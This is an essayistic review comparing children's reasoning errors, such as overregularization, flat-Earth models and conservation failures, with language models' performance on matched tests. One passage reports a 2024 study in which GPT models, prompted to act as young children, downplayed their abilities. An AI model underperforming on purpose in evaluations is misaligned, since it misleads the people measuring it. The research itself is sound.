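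Chalmers concludes only that language models' lack of senses doesn't rule out their thinking, not that they think. Nobody has met a thinker without senses, and intuitions about such beings may be unreliable. But his conclusion is plausible at least for mathematics, because whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on how anything looks or feels.

### Who understands water

Many of these arguments treat perception as contact with the world itself and text as a substitute for it. Scott Alexander questions this in *Meaningful*, a short dialogue on Slate Star Codex. In the dialogue, an AI has written a sentence about two boys who splash each other with water until they are soaked. One child says the AI understands what water is. Another replies that it only knows how the word "water" relates to words like "splash" and "wet", and has no idea how water looks or feels.

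Two chemists overhear them. One remarks that the children don't understand water either, since they don't know that it is made of hydrogen and oxygen, only that a certain clear, shiny look goes with a certain cold, wet feeling. Two angels then say much the same about the chemists, who can talk about "levels even deeper than those" but have no idea what is there. Finally God, alone in the highest heaven, admires the pretty patterns of a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change by fixed rules).

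In a comment under the dialogue, Alexander clarified his view that language, sensations and chemistry are each consistent forms of knowledge that correspond to one another in certain ways. He wrote that people can understand one of these on its own terms, or understand how it corresponds to another, but have less basis for claiming that they understand the real thing while somebody else is only manipulating symbols.

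This is a good reply to the second child, whose knowledge of how water feels is also a set of relations between experiences. But it doesn't make all the levels equal. Water causes sensations, and people's experience of water causes them to write about it, but a new word for water wouldn't change the water. A learner that has only text is therefore further from water than the child is, even if neither has reached the final level.

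A reader called daneelssoul objected that a child knows that the word "water" describes something, while GPT-2 does not know that language describes anything. The reader suggested that a person can follow a method of calculation described in a book because they take the book to be about numbers, whereas GPT-2 would treat the book only as more English to imitate. On this view, a book that explained addition without worked sums would not teach GPT-2 to add. Other readers replied that people also need examples, and that hardly anyone learns to add from a short book.

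The suggestion is useful because it concerns what a learner does with a text, and researchers have since tested something similar. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues further trained language models on descriptions of invented chatbots. One description said that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, but the training included no examples of its answers. When asked to answer as Pangolin, the models could do so in German, but only if the training text had repeated the description in many wordings. So a model can use a description as information about something and not just as a text to imitate. Since Pangolin's answers are also text, the experiment doesn't show that a model connects words with anything outside text.

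Another reader proposed that a computer knows what a word means if it can use the word to do something non-linguistic, such as picking out the picture that someone describes. Models that take images can often do this now, but text-only models cannot.

### Reference and reasoning

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that critics often combine several objections in the claim that models lack any understanding of language. For example, Franke draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy in *Wittgenstein says* to argue that speaking a language means taking part in human practices, such as making promises. A model that generates "I promise" may not have promised anything. But a small child who can't yet make a binding promise can still work out which cup hides a toy, so this objection is not about reasoning.

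If, as conceptual role theory holds, the meaning of "postage stamp" lies in its relations to other concepts, and many of those relations are inferences, then a model that draws the right inferences has much of the meaning. Piantadosi and Hill therefore hold that nobody can determine what a model means from its training objective or data, and that researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to each other. If they are right, research that shows how a model gets from Dallas to Austin is also evidence about meaning.

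Theories about what words refer to have much less bearing on reasoning. In the Twin Earth thought experiment, before the discovery of chemistry, the inhabitants reasoned about "water" in the same steps as people on Earth, though they were referring to a different liquid. People can also refer to the same thing and reason about it differently. Luke and an expert on the history of logic both refer to Peano, but only the expert can work out that Peano is unlikely to have proved what Luke says he did.

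## Why children give confident wrong answers

Hardly anyone concludes from children's confident mistakes that children can't reason, though critics of language models often treat such mistakes as evidence that the models don't. To judge whether the two cases are alike, we need to know why children are wrong. They may be applying a rule too widely, believing a false theory, looking at the wrong feature, misunderstanding the question, trying to please an adult or failing to notice that they don't know.

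### "Goed", "comed" and "foots"

Young English speakers say "goed", "comed" and "foots", forms they don't learn from their parents. They must have picked up a regular pattern and extended it to words that don't follow it. Psychologists call this overregularization. Children often use "came" correctly long before they first say "comed", so they seem to get worse as they get older. Many textbooks describe a stage in which the wrong forms replace the right ones.

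Gary Marcus, whose views on GPT-2 came up earlier, worked with Steven Pinker and others to check this, and they found no such stage. For *Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992), they went through transcripts of the everyday speech of 83 children, which contained 11,521 past tenses of irregular verbs. They measured how often children got these wrong:

error rate = overregularized forms ÷ (overregularized forms + correct irregular forms)

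The median was 2.5%, so a typical child got about 39 out of 40 right.

Children varied a lot, though. In *Overregularization*, an earlier version of the study, Marcus, Ullman and colleagues (1990) report that one boy, Abe, was wrong 23% of the time, and 50% of the time in his worst month. Another boy, Adam, never went above 6% in any month. Even Abe knew many of the correct forms. He once said "Daddy comed" and, in the next sentence, "a doctor came".

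Marcus and colleagues explain the errors as memory lapses. In their account, people memorize irregular past tenses and also have a rule that can add "-ed" to any verb. Recalling "came" blocks the rule, but if a child fails to recall it in time, the rule produces "comed". Adults do the same with verbs they hardly know. Most people would give "shended" as the past tense of "shend", an old verb meaning "to shame", but the correct form is "shent". The account also fits the finding that children make fewer errors on past tenses their parents use often.

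One recorded conversation fits less well with the idea that children make these errors because they fail to recall the irregular form. A child said that a teacher "holded" some baby rabbits. The adult asked about this twice, using "held" each time, and the child finally answered, "No, she holded them loosely." Marcus and colleagues cite this to show that children ignore corrections. But the child had heard "held" only seconds earlier, so it should have been easy to recall.

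Other researchers think the errors are more common. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) gives a rate of 5% to 10%, based on studies of English, German and Spanish. Part of the disagreement is about averaging. In the 1990 figures, 7.0% of all forms were wrong, but excluding Abe, who contributed a large share of the data, lowers the rate to 3.1%. Averages also hide differences between verbs. Abe got the past tense of "say" wrong in 3 of 280 cases (1%) and that of "come" wrong in 54 of 73 (74%), but his combined error rate for the two verbs is 16%.

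Michael Maratsos argues in *More overregularizations after all* (2000) that overall rates of overregularization would be low for most children even if they accepted the wrong forms as real alternatives. He finds substantial periods of overregularization in the children Abe, Adam and Sarah. If he is right, some children treat "comed" as correct alongside "came" for a while, rather than just forgetting "came" now and then.

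### Whether "goed" requires a rule

Marcus and colleagues assume that the child has a rule. But in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland had described a network that makes similar errors without one. The network had 460 input units for the sounds of a verb's basic form and 460 output units for the sounds of its past tense, and no unit stood for a word or a rule. Every input unit had an adjustable connection to every output unit. Training changed these connections to reduce the difference between the network's output and the correct past tense.

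Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, which it learned well. They then added 410 more verbs, most of them regular. For about the next 20 rounds of training, the network favored forms like "comed" over the irregular forms it had already learned, before gradually recovering. They compare this to a honeycomb. A simple rule describes the pattern of its cells, but they think the pattern comes from balls of wax pressing against one another, without the rule being stored anywhere in the wax.

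Rumelhart and McClelland also tested the network on 86 verbs it had not been trained on. For 60 of the 72 regular ones, the correct form was among its stronger responses. But for "mail" it produced "membled" as well as "mailed", and they admit that people are unlikely to make that mistake.

In 1988, Pinker and Prince raised eight objections to the network in *On Language and Connectionism*. (Connectionism explains the mind by networks of simple connected units.) For example, the network could not represent certain words, and it could learn rules found in no human language. They also argued that it gave the wrong explanation of children's errors. The network began to overregularize when the share of regular verbs in its training jumped from 20% to 80%, but children's vocabularies show no such jump. In those that Pinker and Prince examined, about half of the verbs were regular before, during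 and after the time the errors began. The 1992 study also found no link between errors and a growing share of regular verbs. Children started to overregularize when they began to mark the past tense reliably and stopped saying things like "Yesterday I walk".

These objections are strong against that network but weaker against networks in general. Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell trained a more modern network for *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018), and *A Comprehensive Comparison of Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of Inflection* (2022) reports that it addressed many of the earlier network's shortcomings.

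*The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning* (Sabatelli, 2026) shows that a sudden change in the training data isn't necessary either. Sabatelli trained small networks on a curve that followed a regular pattern except in one short stretch, where the correct values were 0.8 higher. The data stayed the same throughout training. In the exceptional stretch, the networks' output first rose to about 0.65 above the regular pattern, then fell back to 0.43, and finally approached 0.8. The networks partly learned the exceptions, lost some of what they had learned and then recovered, much as children do with "came". The relapse was larger when exceptions were rarer. However, it hardly appeared with one of the four curves tested, and a curve is much simpler than English verbs. The result shows that a network can get worse and then better without a rule or a change in its training data, but it doesn't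 show that the same thing happens in children.

Marcus and colleagues have a more specific argument for a rule. Children make fewer errors on irregular verbs that sound like other irregular verbs, as "sing" sounds like "ring". But they don't make more errors on irregular verbs that sound like regular ones, as they should if a single network handled both kinds. Marcus and colleagues therefore suggest that irregular verbs are stored in a memory that works somewhat like Rumelhart and McClelland's network, and that a separate rule handles regular verbs.

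McClelland and Patterson, in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, list other predictions that could settle the matter. If there is a separate rule, children should acquire it suddenly, it should apply in the same way whatever a verb sounds like or means, and brain damage should be able to destroy it while sparing the memory for irregular verbs. If there is a network instead, the opposite should hold in each case. After 25 years of such research, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it was still unclear which side was right. "Goed" is therefore strong evidence that a child has generalized from other verbs, but much weaker evidence about whether the child used a rule or a network to do so.

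### A round Earth with flat ground

Children sometimes seem to get a question wrong because they have a whole theory that is false. Vosniadou and Brewer (1992), in *Mental models of the earth*, asked first-, third- and fifth-graders about the shape of the Earth. Many said that it is round but has an edge people could fall off.

Vosniadou and Brewer argue that most of these children were not contradicting themselves. Children see flat ground and infer that the Earth is flat. When adults tell them that it is round, the children look for a way to believe both. Some imagine a hollow ball with people living on flat ground inside it. Others imagine two Earths, a round one in the sky and a flat one under their feet. According to PsyBlog's *How Children Learn the Earth Isn't Flat*, 12 of the 60 children believed in the hollow ball and eight in the two Earths, while only two believed in a simple flat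 Earth. If Vosniadou and Brewer are right, these children reasoned rather well, and their answers were wrong because they kept assuming that the ground is flat.

In *Children's understanding of the earth in a multicultural community* (2003), Nobes, Moore and colleagues doubt that the children had such theories. The 1992 study relied partly on drawings, and children find it hard to draw a ball with people all around it. Vosniadou and Brewer worked out their list of theories partly from the answers they were classifying, and allowed each child one answer that did not fit. Some of their questions also overlapped. A child who says that the Earth has no edge is unlikely to say that people can fall off it, so those two answers agree even if the child has no theory.

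Nobes and colleagues interviewed 167 children aged four to eight in East London. The children chose a ball, a ball with a flat top or a disc to represent the Earth. They also said whether someone who walked straight ahead for many days would fall off the edge, whether people can live all over the world, and where the sky is. Some children will give consistent answers by luck. A child with an even chance of getting each of four separate questions wrong would get all four wrong one time in 16, and would look like a convinced believer in a flat Earth. So researchers have to show that consistent sets of answers are more common than chance would produce. Nobes and colleagues found no such excess. The answers looked like those of children who had learned separate facts but had not yet put them together.

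The questions can also be ambiguous. The anthropologist Tim Ingold discusses a girl named Darcy, whom Vosniadou and Brewer's scheme would class as believing in two Earths. She agreed that the earth isn't round if "earth" means the ground, but insisted that the planet is round. She was consistent, and most adults would say the same. Nobes, Frede and Panagiotaki (2022) gave the original test to expert astronomers. Many gave answers that would count as evidence of a false theory if a child gave them, and fewer than half were scored as having a coherent scientific view.

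Some children may still have a false theory. Nobes and colleagues mention a 1996 study in which children worked with clay and ready-made models instead of drawings, and some still seemed to believe that the Earth is a hollow ball or a disc, though none seemed to believe in two Earths. Multiple-choice questions may also make children look better informed than they are, since a child can recognize a globe as the approved answer without understanding what it implies. Still, *Is the world round or flat?* (2006) reports that only 10% of 59 children aged six to eight showed any sign of a false theory when offered a full range of answers. Coherent false theories are therefore probably much rarer than the 1992 study suggested. A child who says that the round Earth has an edge may never have compared the two ideas.

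### Longer rows and naughty bears

Jean Piaget designed a well-known test that young children fail. An adult lays out two rows with equal numbers of tokens, and the child agrees that they are equal. The adult then spreads out one row or pushes its tokens together, and asks again whether the rows are equal. According to a teaching sheet by ShortCutsTV (2011), children under seven or eight often think a row contains more tokens after the adult spreads it out. Piaget concluded that they don't yet understand conservation, the principle that rearranging things doesn't change how many there are.

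Children may fail because they attend to length instead of number. Rochel Gelman tested this in 1969 with five-year-olds who had failed Piaget's tasks. She showed them three rows of chips at a time and asked them to pick the two with the same number. Length was sometimes a misleading clue, and the children got a small prize for each right answer. After many such problems, they correctly answered almost all of Piaget's questions about number and length, and more than half of those about liquids and clay, which they had not practiced. They probably already had some understanding of quantity and learned what to look at, since a few days of practice is unlikely to have created that understanding from nothing.

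In a 1974 study, James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson suggested another reason. When an adult deliberately changes a row and then repeats the question, the child may reasonably assume that the change matters to the answer. To test this, they had a "naughty teddy" escape from its box and mess up the row, apparently by accident. Children aged four to six then gave the right answer much more often.

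The video journal JoVE has published a demonstration of this experiment. In one condition, the experimenter says "Now, watch me" and pushes a row of tokens together. In the other, the experimenter cries out that the naughty bear is going to spoil the game, and the bear moves the tokens. Children answered correctly 12% of the time when the experimenter moved the tokens and 62% of the time when the bear did. Because the tokens ended up in the same arrangement in both conditions, many of the children who failed the usual test must have misread what the adult wanted to know.

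The bear may also have helped by distracting children so that they never noticed the change. To test this, Chris Moore and Douglas Frye (1986) ran a version in which the teddy actually added or removed something, and children were more likely to miss it. So part of the improvement could come from children who said "the same" without having looked.

Judith Samuel and Peter Bryant (1984) tried a simpler remedy, asking the question only once, after the change. They tested 252 children aged five to eight with counters, clay and liquid. Out of 12 questions, the five-year-olds got 8.5 wrong on average when they heard each question twice, and 7.3 when they heard it once. The eight-year-olds got 1.7 and 1.3 wrong. Repeating the question misled some children, but age made a far larger difference. Most of the five-year-olds' errors must therefore have another cause.

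### Questions that have no answer

If children try to work out what an adult wants, they may also answer questions they should object to. In 1980, Martin Hughes and Robert Grieve asked five- and seven-year-olds questions such as "Is milk bigger than water?" and "Is red heavier than yellow?" Almost all the children tried to answer. According to Waterman, Blades and Spencer's *Is a jumper angrier than a tree?* (2001), the children did not ask what the questions meant or show any uncertainty.

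Children have some reason to answer this way. Most questions from adults have an answer, and at school the adult usually knows it already. A child who doesn't understand a question may well assume the fault is their own.

In a 2000 study, Waterman and colleagues found that the form of a nonsensical question strongly affects whether children try to answer it. Children between five and eight usually answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a jumper (a sweater) is angrier than a tree. But when a question was open, such as "What do feet have for breakfast?", they mostly said that they didn't know or didn't understand. A child can answer a yes-or-no question without any knowledge by choosing one of the two answers it supplies, but has to invent an answer to an open question.

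Some of the answers were also more sensible than they looked. Many children who had said "no" could explain afterward that the question was silly. A jumper is not angrier than a tree, because jumpers don't get angry, so "no" is a fair reply. A researcher who counts it as a failed attempt to answer has misunderstood the child. Open questions make such misunderstandings less likely, which matters when police officers and courts interview child witnesses.

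### Not noticing what one doesn't know

The children who called the questions silly had noticed something wrong with them. In other cases, children really believe they know the answer. Michaela Rohwer, Daniela Kloo and Josef Perner (2012) asked 92 children aged three to seven whether they knew which toy was in a box. Even three-year-olds answered correctly if they had watched the toy go in, or if they had seen no toys at all. But when the experimenter showed them two toys and then put one in the box out of sight, most children under about five claimed to know which one it was.

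A likely explanation is that young children think they know something whenever an answer comes to mind, and don't ask themselves where their information came from. This works when they have seen nothing, because nothing comes to mind. But after seeing two toys, they can easily think of one, and they don't notice that the other could just as well be the answer.

Children also overestimate their memory. In 1970, John Flavell and colleagues asked children how many pictures in a series of up to ten they could remember in order. Preschool and kindergarten children predicted seven or eight on average but remembered only three or four. Fourth-graders predicted about six and remembered between five and six. Amanda Lipko, John Dunlosky and William Merriman (2009) found that even with practice, preschoolers still predicted too many for the next round, although they could correctly report how many pictures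 they had just remembered. Their predictions may partly reflect how many they hope to remember.

On easier tasks, children's confidence starts to match their accuracy earlier. Emily Hembacher and Simona Ghetti (2014) showed three- to five-year-olds pairs of pictures and asked which one they had seen before and how sure they were. Four- and five-year-olds were surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones, but three-year-olds were not. Yet much younger children can act on uncertainty. Louise Goupil, Margaux Romand-Monnier and Sid Kouider (2016) hid a toy and let 20-month-olds point to where it was. When the infants could turn to a parent for help, they did so more often if they had not seen where the toy went. So children may sense that they don't know something years before they can reliably say so. A four-year-old who confidently says "I know" when they don't may not have noticed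 their ignorance, or may be unable to put it into words.

### Working back from the error to its cause

A wrong answer supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. If a rule with lapses of memory and a network without rules would both produce "comed" in 3% of cases, hearing a child say "comed" doesn't help us choose between them. Odd errors are more useful. "Membled" is hard to explain if the speaker adds "-ed" by a rule, but not if the speaker blends the sounds of many verbs. Errors that children rarely make are useful too. *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* notes that they rarely say "camed", and rarely turn a regular verb into an irregular one by saying "pang" for "pinged". Any theory of how children learn verbs has to explain why they extend the regular pattern so much more readily than irregular ones.

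When several processes lead to the same answer, the only way to tell them apart is to change the task. Suppose two rows have the same number of counters, and a five-year-old says the longer row has more. If the child answers correctly when a bear moves the counters instead of an adult, and would have noticed an extra counter, the adult's behavior probably misled the child. If practice at ignoring length is enough to correct the answer, the child was probably looking at the wrong feature. A child who was guessing will often give a different answer the next day. A child who believes that spreading things out makes more of them should want to spread out candies before eating them, and should be surprised when counting gives the same number as before.

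## Children and models compared: the same tests, and how each learns

Developmental psychologists design tasks to distinguish children who understand something from those who answer correctly by luck or habit. Since 2023, several groups have also given such tasks to language models. Many of the models they tested are now obsolete, so a low score from those years shows only what models could do then.

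### Drawing a circle with a teapot

Suppose someone has to draw a circle without a compass, and can choose a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. The teapot works because they can trace around it, though the ruler is the object that goes with a compass. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, gave problems like this to 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models. Children chose the useful object 85% of the time and adults 96%. GPT-4 chose it 76% of the time, GPT-3.5 59%, and the older text-davinci-003 9%. When asked which object goes best with a compass, GPT-4 (83%) did about as well as adults (85%) and children (88%).

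Yiu and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 9 points below children at finding new uses for things, and suggested that learning from text may not be enough to do this. The children scored 10 points below the adults. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) point out in *Reasoning about Affordances* that nobody infers from this second gap that children can't find new uses for things. They also ran a follow-up with 20 problems of their own that no model could have read before.

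One problem was to sweep a floor without a broom. GPT-4o always chose the wig, because its strands would work somewhat like bristles, while GPT-3.5 never did and treated the wig as a hair accessory. Over all the problems, GPT-4o scored 12 to 14 points below adults when it had to name an object immediately. In a second experiment, it first assessed each object in writing and was right 86% of the time, compared with 88% for adults. The original study had not tried this, so part of GPT-4's deficit there may have come from having to answer at once. However, Gjerde and colleagues tested no children, and adults still scored 8 points higher than GPT-4o when there were nine objects to choose from.

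One of the new problems was to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife. About 80% of people chose a ruler, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o usually chose a peeler. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that knowing a ruler is thin and hard enough to cut soft food may require experience handling objects. That is plausible, but it is based on one question out of 20.

### Alphabets nobody has used before

If "a b" changes to "a c", what does "g h" change to? Most people answer "g i". Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, gave such puzzles to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models. They then repeated them with Greek letters and with an invented alphabet of keyboard symbols, which they showed in order. In that alphabet, the symbols %, !, ^ and # follow @, so if "@ %" changes to "@ !", then "! ^" should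 change to "! #". The percentages of right answers were:

| | Latin letters | Greek letters | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

The University of Amsterdam announced this result in 2025 under the heading "Children score 67%, AI only 34%", and described it as a fundamental difference between human and artificial reasoning. The 34% is the four models' average on the symbols alone. With ordinary letters, GPT-4o did much better than the children.

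The test was also harder on the models in some ways. They could write at most ten tokens, so they had no room to work through a puzzle, whereas a child could think before answering. Stevenson and colleagues also counted answers such as "g c" as errors, though they accept them as possible solutions if the rule is taken to be "replace the last letter with c". People almost never answered this way, but GPT-4o did in 13% of cases. Counting those answers as right would raise its overall score from 65% to 78%, above the children's 66%.

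Still, all four models, unlike the children, did worse as the alphabet became less familiar. Claude 3.5 could usually identify which symbol came before or after another when asked directly, but it often failed to apply this knowledge to a puzzle within ten tokens.

According to *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell had found similar failures in 2024, when people solved 75% of letter puzzles in a set that included altered alphabets and the best of three GPT models solved 49%.

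Newer models have largely overcome this weakness. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, tested five of them on puzzles in a scrambled alphabet, such as sorting letters or repairing a faulty sequence. GPT-5.4 solved 99% of the puzzles that used neighboring letters and 97% of those that used every second letter. People in an earlier study solved 51.5% of the every-second-letter puzzles. The weakest of the five models, GLM-5.3, solved only 59% and 30%, so some models still have the weakness. The study tested no children, and scrambled letters may be easier for a model than symbols.

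The reason the gap closed is less clear. GPT-5.4 scored 89% on the easier puzzles at its lowest reasoning-effort setting and 99% at its highest, so working through a puzzle helps. Part of the gap may therefore have closed because of reinforcement learning, which trains models to reason at length, rather than because of more practice at predicting text.

### Answering from a single word

A four-year-old asked to complete "horse belongs to stable like chicken belongs to" may say "egg", using the strong association between chickens and eggs and ignoring the horse. Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?*, tested whether models do the same. They used answers from 14,006 Dutch children aged 7 to 12 to 872 analogies in an online learning game. Each question had five possible answers, all associated with the third word.

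Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were right about 85% of the time, better than 12-year-olds and about as good as adults. The researchers then removed the first pair of words, leaving only "chicken is to". The eight models they tested were still right 28% to 62% of the time, and adults were right 57% of the time, while guessing would give 20%. Much of the success of both models and people on this test therefore didn't require an analogy.

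Next, the researchers dropped every question that a model had solved from the single word. On the rest, the three best models still scored between 73% and 80%, while 12-year-olds scored between 40% and 44%. Dropping those questions exaggerates the models' lead, because it also removes many of the ones that children find easiest. But the remaining scores do show that these models don't solve analogies by association alone. When the models were wrong, they seldom chose the wrong answer that most children chose. GPT-4o and Gemini made errors somewhat closer to those of adults, though only four adults answered each question.

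Puzzles with pictures gave a different result. In *Do Large Language Models Solve ARC Visual Analogies Like People Do?*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and colleagues (2024) tested visitors aged 3 to 76 at a science museum in Amsterdam. Each puzzle showed one colored grid changing into another, and visitors had to change a third grid in the same way. Children aged three to five solved 17% of the easier puzzles, those aged six to eight solved 50%, and people aged 12 and over solved 80%. The 26 language models averaged 33%. On a harder set, the models averaged 12% and the six- to eight-year-olds 56%.

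Young children who were stuck often copied one of the grids, and so did many of the models, though the GPT models, which were among the best, rarely did. Models also merged the grids, an error that was much rarer in people. The researchers had given the models the grids as digits, one for each color, and some answers looked like arithmetic on those digits, such as purple (6) minus teal (4) making orange (2). A person looking at colored squares has no digits to subtract, so some of the difference comes from the form in which the models received the puzzles.

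These models date from 2023 and early 2024. The museum puzzles were simplified versions of those in ARC, a test that the programmer François Chollet designed to be easy for people and hard for machines. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 solved 76% of a hidden set of the full-difficulty puzzles, after training on public examples of the same type.

### Word problems

Children often get problems like this one wrong: "Alice has 5 apples, and she has 3 more apples than Bob. How many does Bob have?" The word "more" suggests adding, but the answer requires subtracting. Children do better when the problem says that Bob has 3 fewer apples than Alice, although this means the same. In *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving*, Opedal, Stolfo and colleagues (2024) tested versions of the open models Llama 2, Mistral and Mixtral on 500 pairs of new problems that differed only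 in this wording. When one of the Llama chat models reasoned step by step, it solved 67% of the problems with helpful wording and 29% of those with misleading wording. For the strongest model, a version of Mixtral, the figures were 85% and 72%.

Children also do worse on problems that compare two people's apples than on problems in which one person gives apples to another, even when the arithmetic is the same. Most of the models did too. Children make more mistakes when the arithmetic requires carrying or borrowing, as 22 − 3 does, but this third difficulty was largely absent in the models. With three-digit numbers, the same version of Mixtral solved 97% of problems without a carry and 95% of those with one, and most of the other models showed no reliable difference either.

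Opedal and colleagues suggest that the models acquired the first two difficulties from their training text. Adults wrote nearly all of it, and they also make mistakes when the word "more" is misleading, so they may write fewer problems that use it this way. Carrying is hard for children partly because they have to remember a digit while they work on the next column. A network that adds as Claude 3.5 Haiku did, by combining an estimate of the total with the total's last digit, has no digit to carry. Nobody has shown that the models in this study add the same way, but it would explain why they don't share the children's difficulty with carrying.

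The researchers relied on earlier studies of children and tested none themselves. They point out that mistakes typical of children but not of adults would be especially informative, since a model is unlikely to have copied them from adults' writing.

### Six tests and 1,547 children

The broadest of these comparisons is *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026). It uses 309,108 answers from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany, and compares them with the answers of 22 models that take images as well as text. There are six multiple-choice tasks:

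- Math ranges from recognizing numbers to fractions.
- Matrix reasoning asks for the missing picture in a pattern of nine.
- Theory of mind asks what the characters in a story believe or feel.
- Mental rotation asks which of two shapes is a turned version of another and which is its mirror image.
- Sentence understanding asks which of four pictures fits a sentence.
- Vocabulary asks which of four pictures fits a word.

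The program gives harder questions to children who are doing well, so their raw scores are not comparable. The researchers therefore estimate an ability θ for each child and a difficulty δ for each question. Leaving aside lucky guesses, the basic formula is:

P(right answer) = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

A child whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. If the child's ability is one unit above the difficulty, the chance is 73%.

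Larger models generally did better, and the tasks they did poorly on were more often the ones children found hard. But even the largest models' results matched the children's less closely than the results from two halves of the group of children matched each other. The models were too good at vocabulary to fit the children's pattern, and far too bad at mental rotation, where they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Within a task, there was a modest match between the items that were hard for models and those that were hard for children. In math, children had trouble with multiplication and fractions, while models did worst at counting the objects in a picture. Children also found flat shapes easier to rotate than solid ones, while models did better with solid shapes.

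Two solvers can get the same score with quite different mistakes, so Tan and colleagues also compared which wrong answers children and models chose. They ran each model at least ten times on every question and calculated a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(d ‖ m) = Σ d(k) ln [d(k) / m(k)]

Here d(k) is the share of children who chose answer k, and m(k) is the share of the model's runs that did. The divergence is zero if the shares are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose 50% of children choose the right answer, A, 40% choose B, and 5% each choose C and D. A model that chooses A in 50% of its runs, C in 40%, and B and D in 5% each is as accurate as the children, but its divergence from them is 0.73. The researchers calculated the divergence separately for children of different ability.

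In math, sentence understanding and theory of mind, the smallest models answered most like less able children, who were often younger, and larger models answered more like abler children. There was no such pattern in vocabulary or matrix reasoning, where some models matched children better than others, but each usually matched children of all abilities about equally well. In mental rotation, the divergence between models' and children's answers was low for every model, but this means little because each question has only two possible answers and the models were close to guessing.

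The same doubt applies to the small models in the other tasks. If a child who finds a question too hard picks one of four answers at random, and a small model does too, their answers will match without any shared misunderstanding. Luck also affects the measure. A model that would choose D 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of never choosing it in ten runs. The researchers replace such a zero with one trillionth, which alone would add about 1.2 to the divergence in the example above, more than the difference between preferring B and preferring C. One small model's vocabulary score also ranged from 48% to 84% depending on how the researchers worded the instructions.

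Models' results on theory of mind differ from children's in another way. *CogToM* (2026) found a "developmental inversion" in many models, which did better on some tasks that children master late than on some that they master early. Models can also make childlike mistakes on request, so a childlike answer may come from a model that is able to give the right one. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer as children aged one to six would. The models got more questions about false beliefs right when the imaginary child was older.

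Specialized vision networks can do mental rotation well, so the models' failure at it probably isn't a limit of neural networks in general. Tan and colleagues think the models need better visual components.

### Words heard and words read

Models reach their scores after training on far more language than children hear. The organizers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on as much text as a child hears, estimate that children hear between two and seven million words a year. At that rate, a child of eight, the middle of the age range in the alphabet study, has heard between 16 and 56 million words. Llama 3.1, one of the models in that study, was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is about 200,000 to 700,000 times as many.

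In 2023, the psychologist Michael Frank discussed possible reasons for this gap. Children may start with some knowledge of the world, they connect words with what they see and touch, and they learn from people who respond to them. In *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*, Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty (2024) also stress that children learn language by interacting, with several senses at once. They argue that we can learn very little about how people acquire language from similarities between what models and people produce.

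Another suggestion is that a model's training corresponds to human evolution rather than to childhood. On this view it is unfair to compare a model's trillions of words with a child's few million, because the child inherits the results of a much longer process. Ellie Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, finds the idea interesting but knows of no experiments that bear on it. The human genome has about three billion letters of four kinds, so it can hold at most about 0.8 billion bytes, while Llama's training text takes up tens of trillions. Evolution may have passed on very useful ways of learning, but it can't have passed on nearly as much information as that text contains.

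### How much a child sees

The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that the comparison looks very different if it includes sight. In a 2024 interview, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

He put a large model's training text at 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. The child would then have taken in more than 50 times as much data as the model. In later talks he used a lower figure for the optic nerves, two million bytes a second, which gives the child 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes. He also raised the figure for text to about 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes, since newer models learn from more of it, and the two totals are then about equal. The comparison depends heavily on the rate assumed for the optic nerves,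 which is uncertain by a factor of ten.

A common objection is that most visual data is redundant. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives over a hundred million bytes, even on the lower figure, and learns almost nothing from them. Compressing both kinds of data gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Poor-quality video takes about 2.5 million bytes for 30 seconds, as in Rothschild's comparison with *War and Peace*. At that rate, the child's 16,000 hours would fit into about 5 × 10¹² bytes. Gzip, which shrank news articles to about three-eighths of their size, would reduce the model's text only to about 3 × 10¹³ bytes. The compressed text would therefore be larger than the compressed video, though poor-quality video omits much that a child can see.

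LeCun replies that redundancy is useful, because a system can learn by prediction only if some of its data is predictable from the rest. He is right that a system would learn nothing from pure noise. But a child surely learns less from the thousandth hour in the same kitchen than from the first, so a count of bytes doesn't measure how much the child learned or how much there was to learn.

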